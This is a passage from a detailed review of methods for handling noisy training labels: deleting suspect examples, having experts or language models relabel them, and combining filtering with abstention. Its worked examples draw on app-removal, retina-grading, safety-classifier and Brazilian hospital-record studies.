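| None | 0 | 0.791 | 76% | 70% |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.790 | 76% | 70% |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.788 | 76% | 70% |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.785 | 76% | 72% |
| Logistic regression disagrees | 185,451 | 0.768 | 73% | 75% |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | 0.769 | 73% | 75% |

No deletion improved the AUC. Switching the labels of the apps flagged by all three detectors did not help either. In the last two rows, recall rose by about 5 points, so the model missed fewer cases, but the AUC fell, so it ranked the apps less accurately. Recall probably rose because more "stable" apps than "removed" ones were deleted, which makes the model more likely to predict removal. Lowering the original model's cut-off would also raise recall, without deleting anything.

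Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give three reasons why filtering failed. One is that too few apps were flagged to make a difference. This is plausible for the deletion of the 5,288 apps flagged by all three detectors, which are under 1% of the training set, but it doesn't explain why larger deletions did harm.

Their next explanation is that the larger deletions removed difficult but useful apps. They say the loss grew with the number of apps deleted, but their figures do not quite fit this. Deleting the apps that logistic regression got wrong lowered AUC four times as much as deleting those whose labels differed from their neighbours', although it removed only 14% more apps. The choice of apps must therefore have mattered as well as the number. Logistic regression can represent only simple patterns, so deleting its mistakes probably removed many of the examples from which a more flexible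 model could learn complicated ones. Deleting the same number of apps at random would have tested this, but the researchers did not run that control.

The third explanation is that the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so a model that learned Google's real decisions would be penalised for it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without a corrected test set. The experiment still shows how filtering affects a simpler task, predicting whether an app will disappear for any reason. The labels are accurate for that task, so the filters were deleting correctly labelled hard instances, which made the predictions slightly worse.

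As evidence that the flagged labels were inconsistent, Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model only on apps flagged by all three detectors. Its AUC on the test set was 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But two of the detectors choose apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern, and a model trained on such apps will learn the reverse of that pattern even if every label is right.

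Suppose that 70 of 100 neglected apps disappear and 30 of 100 recently updated apps do. A detector that flags exceptions to this pattern will pick the 30 neglected apps that stayed and the 30 updated apps that disappeared. A model trained on those 60 learns to predict that neglected apps will stay and updated ones will disappear. Its AUC on all 200 apps would be 0.30, even though every label is correct. The detector based on unusual features doesn't look for such exceptions, and a model trained only on the apps it flagged had an AUC of 0.60.

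A comparison with two malware scanners is better evidence. Among removed apps that both scanners rated as malicious by the strictest standard, the share flagged by all three detectors was 43% of the share among all removed apps. This fits the idea that many flagged apps were voluntary withdrawals, but Google could also have removed them for spam or other violations that a malware scanner would not detect.

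### What predicts a gain from filtering

Developers have no reliable formula for predicting whether a filter will help. Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, describe the theoretical basis of filters like Brodley and Friedl's as limited. The noise rate is the best-documented influence on whether filtering helps, but the experiments also point to three others.

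The pattern of the errors affects how much noise a filter can tolerate. If 70% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct label accounts for 30% of each class and each wrong label for about 8%. If the errors are concentrated in one or two wrong classes, a wrong label can be more common than the correct one. When Kröber and colleagues concentrated the errors this way at 70% noise, filtering mostly lowered accuracy.

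A triage dataset with two classes always has concentrated errors, because a wrong label can only be the other class. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect the 15.5-point gain reported at 50% noise, because if half the labels in a two-class dataset were wrong at random, they would carry no information.

The number of examples left after filtering also matters. In some of Kröber and colleagues' tests at 70% noise, filtering left less than 10% of the training set, and the networks overfitted. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce, because it deletes fewer correct examples, and the majority filter when data are plentiful. But a large dataset can contain very few examples of the class that matters most, as the fire records did. None of these experiments varied dataset size alone, so its separate effect is uncertain.

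A filter helps most when the model would otherwise memorise the wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl's results on one of the image datasets show this in the contrast between the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training label, and the linear classifier, which has to fit one simple rule per class.

| Training labels | Nearest neighbour | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No errors added | 96.2% | 90.2% |
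| 28% wrong, unfiltered | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| 28% wrong, majority filter | 89.0% | 90.7% |

Filtering improved the nearest-neighbour classifier's score by 12.5 points but the linear classifier's by only 4.5. Switching to the linear classifier without deleting any data raised the score by 9.7 points. With no errors added, the same switch would have lowered it by 6 points, so a team needs a rough estimate of its noise rate before deciding whether to switch.

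## Experiments in which people relabelled the data

Unlike deletion, correcting a suspect label keeps the patient in the training set, but it costs an expert's time and can add new errors.

Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, built a tool that shows a person the examples whose labels differ from a trained classifier's predictions. They also distinguish labellers who misjudge a single example from those who misunderstand a whole class. For example, a labeller might confuse handwritten ones and sevens because Europeans and Americans write them differently. The case for correction is strong when a labeller has misunderstood a class, because clarifying one rule can fix hundreds of labels, while a filter might delete all the affected examples.

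### Majority vote and discussion

When several experts label the same case and disagree, a hospital can take the majority label, let a senior colleague decide, or have the experts discuss the case until they agree, which is usually called adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority voting with adjudication on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can damage sight. Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale, then discussed all the ones they had disagreed on.

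After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, they had found between 74% and 82% of these. By majority vote, they had found 88% and graded 22 of the 25 they missed as showing no disease. False alarms were rare, so discussion mostly corrected missed cases.

Majority voting removes mistakes that only one expert makes, but not those that most of the experts share. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, caused 69 of these disagreements. Another 39 involved image artefacts, such as marks from dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists had mostly mistaken for disease.

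The same three specialists produced the consensus, so it is not an independent check on them. A persuasive specialist could have talked the other two into a wrong grade.

### Adjudicated labels and image resolution

Krause and colleagues also built a model that did much better than its predecessor. They trained it on about 1.7 million photographs that nobody had adjudicated, and used another 3,737 photographs, which specialists had adjudicated, only to choose settings such as the image resolution and the architecture. The study therefore can't show what relabelling a training set achieves, and the researchers list that as future work.

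The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Model | Scored on majority vote | Scored on consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 299 × 299 pixels | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, 779 × 779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model, 779 × 779 pixels | 0.986 | 0.986 |

On the consensus labels, higher resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the 0.044 gain. The other 0.026 comes from several changes made together, including more training photographs, a second source of labels, a newer architecture and new tuning. The adjudicated photographs guided the tuning, but the table includes no model tuned the same way using ordinary labels, so the share of the 0.026 due to adjudication is unknown.

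The adjudicated consensus labels made it easier to judge changes to the model. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus labels, but by less than 0.01 against the majority labels. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the lower resolution. Human graders often missed microaneurysms too, so a model that learned to detect them would often have been marked wrong against the majority labels, and a team with only those labels might have rejected the higher resolution.

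### Reviewing the most suspect cases first

Three specialists can't discuss 100,000 files, so the order of review matters. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank cases by how wrong the label looks, minus how ambiguous the case looks. For a case with one recorded label, the score is

Φ = −ln p(recorded label) − H

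where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p ln p over all classes. Entropy is highest when the model considers every class equally likely. Suppose a patient's label is "critical" and the model gives that label a probability of 2%. The score is 3.9 − 0.1 = 3.8. At 40%, it is 0.92 − 0.67, or about 0.24, so this patient's file waits. Ambiguous cases go to the back because more experts have to read them before one label has a majority.

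With two classes and one label per case, subtracting the entropy does not change the order of the cases whose labels are probably wrong according to the model, because in these cases Φ always falls as p rises, just as −ln p does. This may be why Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy mattered less on chest X-rays, which they sorted into two classes. A triage desk that sorts patients into "critical" and "can wait" could use the log loss alone.

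The X-ray test used 26,684 images. Software had extracted the original labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists later reviewed the images for signs of pneumonia. About 12.6% of the starting labels were wrong, including some errors that the researchers added. Reviewing the images in ranked order raised the share of correct labels to 90% with a third as many expert readings as reviewing them in random order. On small photographs, ranked order took two-fifths as many readings as random order.

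In these tests, the researchers simulated each reading by drawing a label at random from the distribution of opinions on that image, instead of having an expert reread it. Readers simulated this way make independent mistakes, whereas the ophthalmologists in the retina study often made the same mistake.

The researchers also measured how much relabelling improved a classifier, using small photographs with 30% of the labels wrong. They relabelled about a third of the training images and tested the classifier on correctly labelled images. Their results are in a two-by-two table, with an extra row for perfect labels.

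| Training labels | Ordinary network | Network pre-trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong | 64.1% | 78.7% |
| After ranked relabelling | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| All correct | 73.6% | 80.7% |

Pre-training here means that the network first learned general visual features from images alone. This is a model-centric change if it uses no extra images. Pre-training raised accuracy by 12 points on average, compared with 4.2 for relabelling. The ordinary network did worse with perfect labels than the pre-trained one did with noisy labels. The gains also overlapped, since relabelling added 6.8 points to the ordinary network's accuracy but only 1.6 to the pre-trained one's.

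Relabelling did better against noise-robust training. ELR, a method that discourages a network from memorising wrong labels, reached 67.0% on the noisy labels, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary network after relabelling. This is unsurprising because relabelling adds information that ELR lacks.

Correcting more labels does not always produce a more accurate classifier, however. When the researchers instead reviewed the images the model was most uncertain about, they corrected far fewer labels with the same budget, but the resulting classifier was about as accurate (68.3%, compared with 68.4% for ranked review using the same type of network). Reviewing labels near the boundary between classes may improve a classifier more than fixing obvious mistakes, even if fewer of those labels are wrong.

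Evidence from real labels also supports starting with the most suspect cases. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied 1,892 photographs from ImageNet's 50,000-photograph validation set that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The other 39% were hard photographs without a wrong label, and automatic deletion would have removed them too. Checking only those 1,892 photographs would find roughly a fifth of the wrong labels in the validation set.

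Ranking can fail completely when errors are common and consistent, as with the mislabelled clothing photographs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, traces such errors to category boundaries that nobody had specified. A hospital should therefore also have doctors reread a random sample.

In a field study, *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025), students reported their location every half hour, and an app asked them to recheck their reports when these contradicted a model's predictions from their phone's sensor data. On most days, the students left more than half of these requests unanswered. When they did answer, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time. Their corrections did not make the model more accurate than one trained without such requests.

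### What a review costs

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, and 500 of them (5%) have a wrong label. Its error detector has 60% recall, so it flags 300 of the wrong labels. Its precision is 40%, so it flags 300 / 0.4 = 750 records in all. If doctors read all 750 and make no mistakes, they fix 300 labels and leave 200 wrong. Finding 300 errors by reading records at random would take about 6,000 readings, eight times as many.

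Doctors do make mistakes, though. The table also shows what happens if they choose the wrong one of two labels 5% of the time.

| Records read | Doctors' error rate | Errors fixed | Errors added | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 flagged | 0% | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| 750 at random | 0% | 38 | 0 | 462 |
| All 10,000 | 0% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 flagged | 5% | 285 | 23 | 238 |
| All 10,000 | 5% | 475 | 475 | 500 |

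Rereading the whole archive with a 5% error rate achieves nothing, because the doctors add as many errors as they fix. In general, if a share π of the records they read are mislabelled and they err at a rate e, each reading removes on average

π(1 − e) − (1 − π)e = π − e

wrong labels. A single review is therefore worthwhile only where labels are wrong more often than the reviewer is. The detector helps by raising π from 5% to 40%. Second opinions help by lowering e, but less than the arithmetic of independent votes suggests if the doctors share blind spots.

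A precision of 40% may be optimistic. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled programmers' conversations as toxic or not, and a second model flagged 1,874 labels as doubtful. Two researchers reviewed the flagged labels and changed 169, or 9%. At that rate, fixing 300 labels would require reviewing about 3,300. Of the 169 changes, 155 corrected the more harmful kind of mistake, in which a toxic conversation was labelled non-toxic.

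If the hospital deleted its 750 flagged records, 200 of the remaining 9,250 labels would be wrong, or 2.2%, compared with 2.0% after perfect correction. Deletion would therefore achieve almost the same label error rate without any relabelling, but it would also discard 450 correctly labelled records, which probably include many of the atypical patients.

### Label audits at OpenAI

Companies that offer language models use classifiers to detect harmful requests and replies, and these classifiers have their own labelling problems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

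Random audits were nearly useless because harmful text was rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so 1,000 random prompts would usually contain none. For each category, the auditors instead checked 10 examples that labellers had marked as harmful, which exposed false alarms. They also checked 10 to which the model gave more than a 50% chance of being harmful, which exposed harmful text that labellers had missed. Auditors and labellers met regularly to discuss borderline cases and make the instructions more precise.

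Markov and colleagues looked for errors already in the training set by cross-validating on two halves of the data and flagging disputed labels. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of those had wrong labels, labellers redid every flagged example. At exactly 30%, labellers read a little over three examples for each label they correct. The team doesn't explain why it chose 30%, but the π − e formula suggests why some threshold makes sense.

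They also tried adding a large amount of text written by a language model, labelled harmful if they had asked for harmful text and harmless if they had not, but this made the classifier worse. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled five toxicity datasets, singles out ToxiGen as particularly noisy because its labels also described the kind of text requested rather than what the model wrote.

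### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now do much of the label checking at very low cost. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset of Tamil telephone speech for training software to detect when a caller has finished speaking. Simple rules had produced the original labels. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, checked about 16,000 clips for $5.69 and changed 53% of the "not finished" labels. A human listener had found a similar share of them wrong.

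The model agreed with the human on 192 of 197 clips (97.5%). With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be from about 94% to 99%. The team had also compared seven models on those same clips, which slightly inflates the winner's score. Even so, a relabeller with an error rate of a few percent is very useful when half the labels in a class are wrong. By the π − e formula, it would help much less with a hospital archive in which 5% of the labels are wrong.

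Developers of harmful-content classifiers use language models in a similar way. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets. They accepted a label when models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed on whether the example was unsafe and on the type of harm, which settled 20,133 examples. People decided the other 12,327. This method reserves human time for the examples on which models disagree, but nobody reviews an example that all three models mislabel in the same way.

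Mo and colleagues then trained existing classifiers on the new labels. One classifier's accuracy on test examples from the same sources rose from 70.0% to 88.2%. But the 70.0% was measured before any of this training, so the gain includes the ordinary benefit of learning the task and cannot be attributed to better labels.

Some audits change labels mostly in one direction. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with about 21% of the labels in a collection of safety datasets. Of the 10,079 text labels it changed, 9,738 went from violation to harmless and only 341 went the other way. The researchers, who work for a company that sells such safeguards, say many original labels relied on keywords and ignored context. That is plausible, but if the model was too lenient, the new labels would teach a classifier to let harmful text through. The researchers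 read samples as a check but gave no error rate. They were more cautious with images and kept every existing violation label.

The audit covered as many examples as the training and test sets combined, so Gemini's output seems to have influenced the test labels too. A classifier trained on Gemini's labels would then score well partly by matching Gemini's output.

Human reviewers still find errors after automated checks. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether AI agents behaved safely, two people independently reviewed each example and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk.

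### Correction and deletion on the same examples

When developers review their own classifier's apparent mistakes, they often conclude that the labels were wrong. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels from HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Two researchers judged 335 of these labels problematic. If all 335 counted in the classifier's favour, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 86%. That would be too generous, because the classifier can be wrong even when the label is problematic, and nobody reviewed the 1,325 cases where the classifier and the label agreed but might both have been wrong.

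HateXplain is also one of four training sets in an unusually direct comparison of deleting training examples with relabelling them. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) wanted classifiers to recognise veiled hate, which avoids openly offensive words. They wrote 500 carefully labelled test sentences with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each sentence a classifier got wrong, they found the most similar training examples that carried the label the classifier had wrongly given. They either deleted these examples or had GPT-4o relabel them.

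The table averages their results over 12 combinations of training and test set in each column.

| Training data | Recall, harmful speech in general | F1, harmful speech in general | F1, veiled hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Suspect examples deleted | 81% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Suspect examples relabelled | 80% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Relabelling did no better than deletion on average. Both made the classifiers catch more harmful speech and raise more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off for flagging speech might have done the same without changing the data. The researchers chose how many rounds of deletion to run by looking at the results, which could have inflated the deletion figures in particular.

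Almohaimeed and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o is worse than human experts at recognising veiled hate, so the experiment provides little evidence of what expert correction would have achieved. The share of data deleted ranged from 6% of one training set to 49% of another. Deleting half of a dataset removes far more than labelling mistakes, and the experiment did not include random deletion for comparison.

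### Disagreement that is not error

Sometimes experts disagree because the case has no clear answer. Imagine 100 patients with the same chest pain and normal vital signs, 30 of whom turn out to be critical. If doctors judge such patients accurately, about 30% of their opinions on each patient will be "critical". A hospital can turn those opinions into training data in several ways.

| Treatment of the 100 records | Risk the model learns for such patients |
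|---|---|
| One majority label, "can wait" | Close to 0% |
| The share of votes, 30% "critical" | About 30% |
| Deletion | Whatever it infers from other patients |

With vote shares, the loss on each record is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), where q is the predicted risk, and this loss is smallest at q = 30%. If the hospital sends everyone above a 10% predicted risk for a blood test, it tests all 100 patients using the model trained on vote shares and none using the model trained on majority labels. Majority labels remove the uncertainty in the votes, so although they look cleaner, they make the model confidently wrong about 30 people.

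One opinion per patient can also be enough. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) proves that if labellers choose each class with its true probability given the features, a classifier trained on their labels has the same expected error rate as one trained on the true classes. In the chest-pain example, labellers would mark about 30 of the 100 records "critical". Some of these might be the wrong records, but the model would still learn a risk of 30%, so changing those labels to match the majority would do harm.

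This condition is hard to meet, because doctors' votes measure their opinions, which can differ from patients' actual risk. In the retina study, whole panels leaned towards missing disease, so the share of votes would also have understated the risk. Small panels also give rough estimates. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) describes a dataset that records the share of raters who found each online comment toxic. Most comments had only four or six raters, and with four, the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

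Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, and clarifying them is a better remedy than using vote shares or deleting examples. The retina specialists found that the standard definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on sharper ones. OpenAI's meetings about borderline text served the same purpose. If a triage team disagrees about what "critical" means, the hospital should settle the definition before it collects more votes. Where its records show what later happened to each patient, it can train the classifier on those outcomes instead.

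## Hospital case studies of filtering combined with abstention

Valeriano's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning for healthcare* (2024), proposes a method for projects without an expert to review the data. It automatically deletes the hardest training cases, then lets the model abstain when its prediction for a patient is uncertain. Valeriano and colleagues tested the method on Brazilian health records in a paper published online in October 2025 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in January 2026. They report results for filtering and abstention separately and together, so readers can compare their effects.

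### How the method works

The method has four steps:

1. Seven models score the instance hardness of every training record, using cross-validation repeated five times.
2. The developers delete the hardest share of each class. They filter each class separately so that the rarer class does not become rarer still.
3. They train XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, on the remaining records and adjust its probabilities with a calibration curve.
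4. The finished model abstains on any patient for whom its confidence is below a threshold, T_r.

A second threshold, T_f, controls the filtering. Valeriano and colleagues define it as a hardness cut-off above which they delete a record, but the values they report are shares of records deleted. A T_f of 0.100 in their results means that they deleted the hardest 10% of each class.

They choose both thresholds by minimising a cost function:

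Cost = 4(1 − F₁) + R + (1 − C)

Here F₁ is the macro-F1 score, R is the share of patients on whom the model abstains, and C is the model's mean confidence. With these weights, a one-point gain in macro-F1 offsets abstaining on four more patients in every hundred. Users can change the weights to suit their priorities.

To find the thresholds, the researchers divided the training data five times into 70% for training and 30% for validation. They tried deleting between 10% and 50% of the training part, then searched more finely around the best result. For each filtered model, they tried values of T_r from 0.5 to 1. They picked the pair of thresholds with the lowest average cost, retrained on all the training data with those settings, and tested the model on separate patients. They filtered only the records used for training, so the hard cases stayed in the test sets.

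### Dengue, referrals and COVID-19

The first task was to predict which dengue patients would need to be hospitalized, using the symptoms and existing illnesses recorded on Brazilian clinics' case report forms. The model was trained on 2023 cases and tested on cases from the first weeks of 2024, a year in which dengue surged nationwide.

The second task was to predict whether a physician would approve a general practitioner's request for a specialist appointment. These records had no dates, so the researchers held out a random tenth of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in a later year or another region.

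In the third case study, the model used blood tests taken on admission to predict whether a COVID-19 patient would become a severe case, meaning a long stay (the cut-off was 14 days) or death. The training patients came from one hospital in São Paulo and the test patients from another.

| Task | Training records | Test records | Deleted from each class | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
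| Dengue admission | 29,920 | 14,345 | 10% | 94% |
| Specialist referral | 19,355 | 2,151 | 35% | 82% |
| Severe COVID-19 | 1,432 | 185 | 30.6% | 88% |

### Filtering without abstention

Filtering changed little when the model had to decide every case. The table shows precision and recall for patients who needed admission, requests the physician approved, and severe COVID-19 cases.

| Task | Precision, unfiltered | Precision, filtered | Recall, unfiltered | Recall, filtered |
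|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue admission | 66.4% | 65.6% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Specialist referral | 71.8% | 73.9% | 79.6% | 72.4% |
| Severe COVID-19 | 58.1% | 57.5% | 64.2% | 62.7% |

The largest change was in the referrals, where the filtered model mostly replaced one kind of error with another. It wrongly approved about 70 fewer of the 2,151 requests but wrongly refused about 90 more. A wrongly refused patient can appeal, but may start treatment later.

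Valeriano and colleagues also tried filtering by influence values, deleting the records that seemed to most harm predictions for other patients. On the COVID-19 data, they used the cost function to set the share of records deleted, which came to 45%. Recall for severe cases fell from 64.2% to 47.8%, so the model found 32 of the 67 severe patients instead of 43. Its accuracy still rose from 70.3% to 73.0%, because false alarms fell from 31 to 15. As with the fire records, accuracy alone would have made a harmful filter look like an improvement. The researchers attribute the loss of recall to the deletion of informative cases. A change in class balance can't explain it, because they deleted the same share of each class.

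These results agree with the group's earlier experience. Valeriano and colleagues report that in a study for IJCNN 2025, a neural networks conference, filtering sometimes harmed performance on test data, and its gains did not always carry over to data from other sources. They added abstention for that reason.

### More confidence, same accuracy

Filtering did have one large effect, which was to make the models more confident. The paper gives recall for each class but not overall accuracy, which is the average of the two recalls weighted by class size. For the unfiltered dengue model, this is 0.603 × 71.6% + 0.397 × 85.5% = 77.1%. The accuracy figures in the rest of this section come from similar calculations using the paper's rounded results.

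| Task | Confidence, unfiltered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Confidence, filtered | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue admission | 86.7% | 77.1% | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Specialist referral | 60.0% (probably 73.7%) | 70.7% | 94.9% | 69.8% |
| Severe COVID-19 | 71.2% | 70.3% | 93.6% | 69.7% |

The paper's figure of 60.0% for mean confidence on the referrals can't be right. Confidence is never below 50% when there are two classes, and the same model decided 31% of the referrals with a mean confidence of 86.8%, so its overall mean must be at least 61%. The table probably swaps this figure with the 73.7% printed below it for a different measure.

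In a well-calibrated model, mean confidence equals accuracy. Before filtering, the two were within one point of each other for the COVID-19 model and, if the correction is right, within about three for the referral model. After filtering, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 points on dengue, 25 on referrals and 24 on COVID-19.

Deleting hard cases can make a model overconfident, much as majority labels can. If 70 of 100 dengue patients with the same symptoms are admitted, the 30 who went home have a hardness of about 0.7, so the filter is likely to delete them. The new model learns that admission is almost certain for such patients, although 30 in every 100 of next year's patients with these symptoms will still go home.

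The calibration step should catch this, but it apparently uses the same filtered records, which make the model look almost always right because the exceptions have been removed. Calibrating on unfiltered records from patients the model had not trained on would probably bring its stated confidence much closer to its actual accuracy.

Removing some calibration examples can be justified when many labels are wrong. *LWCal* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating on noisy labels, reports that keeping the 80% to 90% of calibration examples with the lowest loss worked better than keeping them all. But the result was sensitive to the cut-off, and trimming could discard legitimate hard cases. The final method therefore gives suspect examples less weight instead of deleting them.

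Overconfidence matters for safety because abstention relies on the confidence score. The next table shows how many predictions met the confidence requirement and how many of those were wrong.

| Task and required confidence | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue admission, 94% | About 680 wrong of 5,480 | About 2,360 wrong of 12,030 |
| Specialist referral, 82% | About 90 wrong of 660 | About 570 wrong of 1,980 |
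| Severe COVID-19, 88% | None made | 42 wrong of 161 |

The unfiltered COVID-19 model never reached 88% confidence for any test patient. The filtered model did so for 161 of the 185, and in 18 of its 42 mistakes it classified severe patients as low-risk. Valeriano and colleagues suggest placing low-risk patients in ordinary beds to keep intensive care free, and the model's output would have given staff little reason to question these 18 classifications.

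On the referral requests each model decided, the unfiltered model had a mean confidence of 86.8% and was right 86.7% of the time, while the filtered model had a mean confidence of 97.3% and was right 71.3% of the time. Valeriano and colleagues report that Brazil's public health system is already using their model to automate some referral decisions in a closely monitored trial, but they do not give the trial's settings or error rate.

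### Comparing at equal coverage

Valeriano and colleagues conclude that filtering and abstention work best together. On the dengue data, the combination decided 84% of cases, while abstention alone decided 38%, though more accurately. But they tested abstention alone with the 94% threshold they had selected for the filtered model using the cost function. Filtering had inflated that model's confidence, so the same threshold was much stricter for the unfiltered model. On the COVID-19 data, the threshold was so strict that the unfiltered model decided no cases.

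The comparison would be fairer if each model had its own threshold, set so that both make predictions for the same share of patients. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers choose a target coverage and, after training, find the threshold that achieves it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) evaluates abstaining classifiers by their full accuracy-coverage curve.

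The dengue results allow a rough version of this comparison, because the researchers also ran the unfiltered model with an 82% threshold while testing influence values.

| Dengue model | Confidence required | Coverage | Accuracy on decided cases | Admissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 100% | 77.1% | About 830 |
| Filtered | None | 100% | 76.6% | About 800 |
| Filtered | 94% | 84% | 80.4% | About 510 |
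| Unfiltered | 82% | 75% | 82.5% | About 410 |
| Unfiltered | 94% | 38% | 87.5% | About 80 |

The combination's 84% coverage lies between two of the unfiltered model's points, 75% and 100%. It is about a third of the way from the first to the second, so a straight line between their accuracies gives

82.5% − 0.34 × (82.5% − 77.1%) = 80.6%

The combination scored 80.4%. Interpolating the number of errors instead of the accuracy gives 80.3% for the unfiltered model. A hospital could achieve that figure by choosing at random, for each patient, whether to apply the 82% threshold or accept every prediction. With either interpolation, filtering added essentially nothing on dengue. Missed admissions were also similar, at about 510 for the combination and 550 (interpolated) for the unfiltered model.

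On the referrals, filtering combined with abstention decided 92% of cases and was right on 71.3% of those. Interpolation puts the unfiltered model's accuracy at that coverage between 71.3% and 72.6%. This estimate is less certain because the nearest points are far apart, at 31% and 100% coverage.

Valeriano and colleagues also tested the method on three public benchmark datasets. The largest, with 1,127 test molecules, involved predicting whether a molecule would produce a biological response. With filtering and abstention combined, the model decided 91% of cases and was right on 80.5% of those. Without filtering, its accuracy at the same coverage would be about 82%, estimated by interpolation.

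The combination did better on the COVID-19 data, where it was right on 119 of the 161 patients it decided, or 73.9%. With a threshold of 58%, the unfiltered model decided 166 and was right on 117, or 70.5%. If it had abstained on five more patients, it would have made between 44 and 49 errors, compared with the combination's 42. This difference of two to seven errors comes from a single test and could easily be chance. The combination also did better on a set of 46 lymph node cases, where it was right on 28 of 29 decisions and the unfiltered model on 23 of 25.

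The remaining dataset, on heart disease, shows how unstable results on small datasets can be. The filter deleted 0.6% of 205 training records, or about one patient. Without abstention, correct predictions on the 89 test patients rose from 78 to 85. One deletion is unlikely to have caused this change. When one class is much smaller, the researchers balance the classes by discarding records at random, and a different random selection could change the results this much. The reported shares imply that only five of the 89 test patients did not have heart disease. Repeating the final training several times would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

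### Why the cost function favours filtering

The cost function falls as a model's confidence rises, whether or not its predictions are right. Suppose two models both classify every case with a macro-F1 of 0.75. One has a mean confidence of 75% and costs 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. The other has 100% confidence in every prediction and costs 1.00. The search would choose the second model, which gives doctors no indication of when it might be wrong.

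This affects how filtering combined with abstention compares with the original model, which uses neither. The table shows the cost function's values for both sets of test results, with and without the confidence term, using the corrected confidence for the referrals.

| Task | Original model, full cost | Combination, full cost | Original model, no confidence term | Combination, no confidence term |
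|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue admission | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Specialist referral | 1.48 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Severe COVID-19 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

Combining filtering with abstention gives the lowest (best) full cost on all three tasks, but without the confidence term it does so only on COVID-19, and by very little. The results also depend on the weights, and a hospital that valued coverage less would find any kind of abstention more attractive. Replacing mean confidence with the gap between confidence and accuracy would at least stop the metric from rewarding overconfidence.

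The same problem affects the paper's statistical tests, which compare the methods' full cost across the six datasets. Valeriano and colleagues call the tests weak evidence because there were so few datasets, but adding more would not remove the bias from the confidence term.

The researchers considered comparing whole curves of performance against coverage. They decided against it because the highest curve would have belonged to a model trained on only half of the COVID-19 data, whose macro-F1 stayed at about 0.65 over most thresholds. Models trained on more of the data started lower but reached nearly 0.8 when they abstained more often. However, the researchers had plotted performance against the confidence threshold, which means something different for each model. Plotting it against the share of patients each model classified would have shown which model did best at the coverage a hospital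 wanted.

They argue for the combination on practical grounds. It kept far more predictions than abstention alone at the same threshold, and the models' performance varied less between thresholds after filtering. They also argue that even a partly automated system could relieve overloaded staff. This is a good argument for abstention, but lowering the threshold on the unfiltered model could also keep more predictions.

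The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one learning algorithm, with fixed settings, and that other algorithms could respond differently to filtering. Because the settings were fixed, the study also can't compare filtering with tuning the model. They calculated hardness only once, without tuning the seven models, and kept the weights of the cost function fixed.

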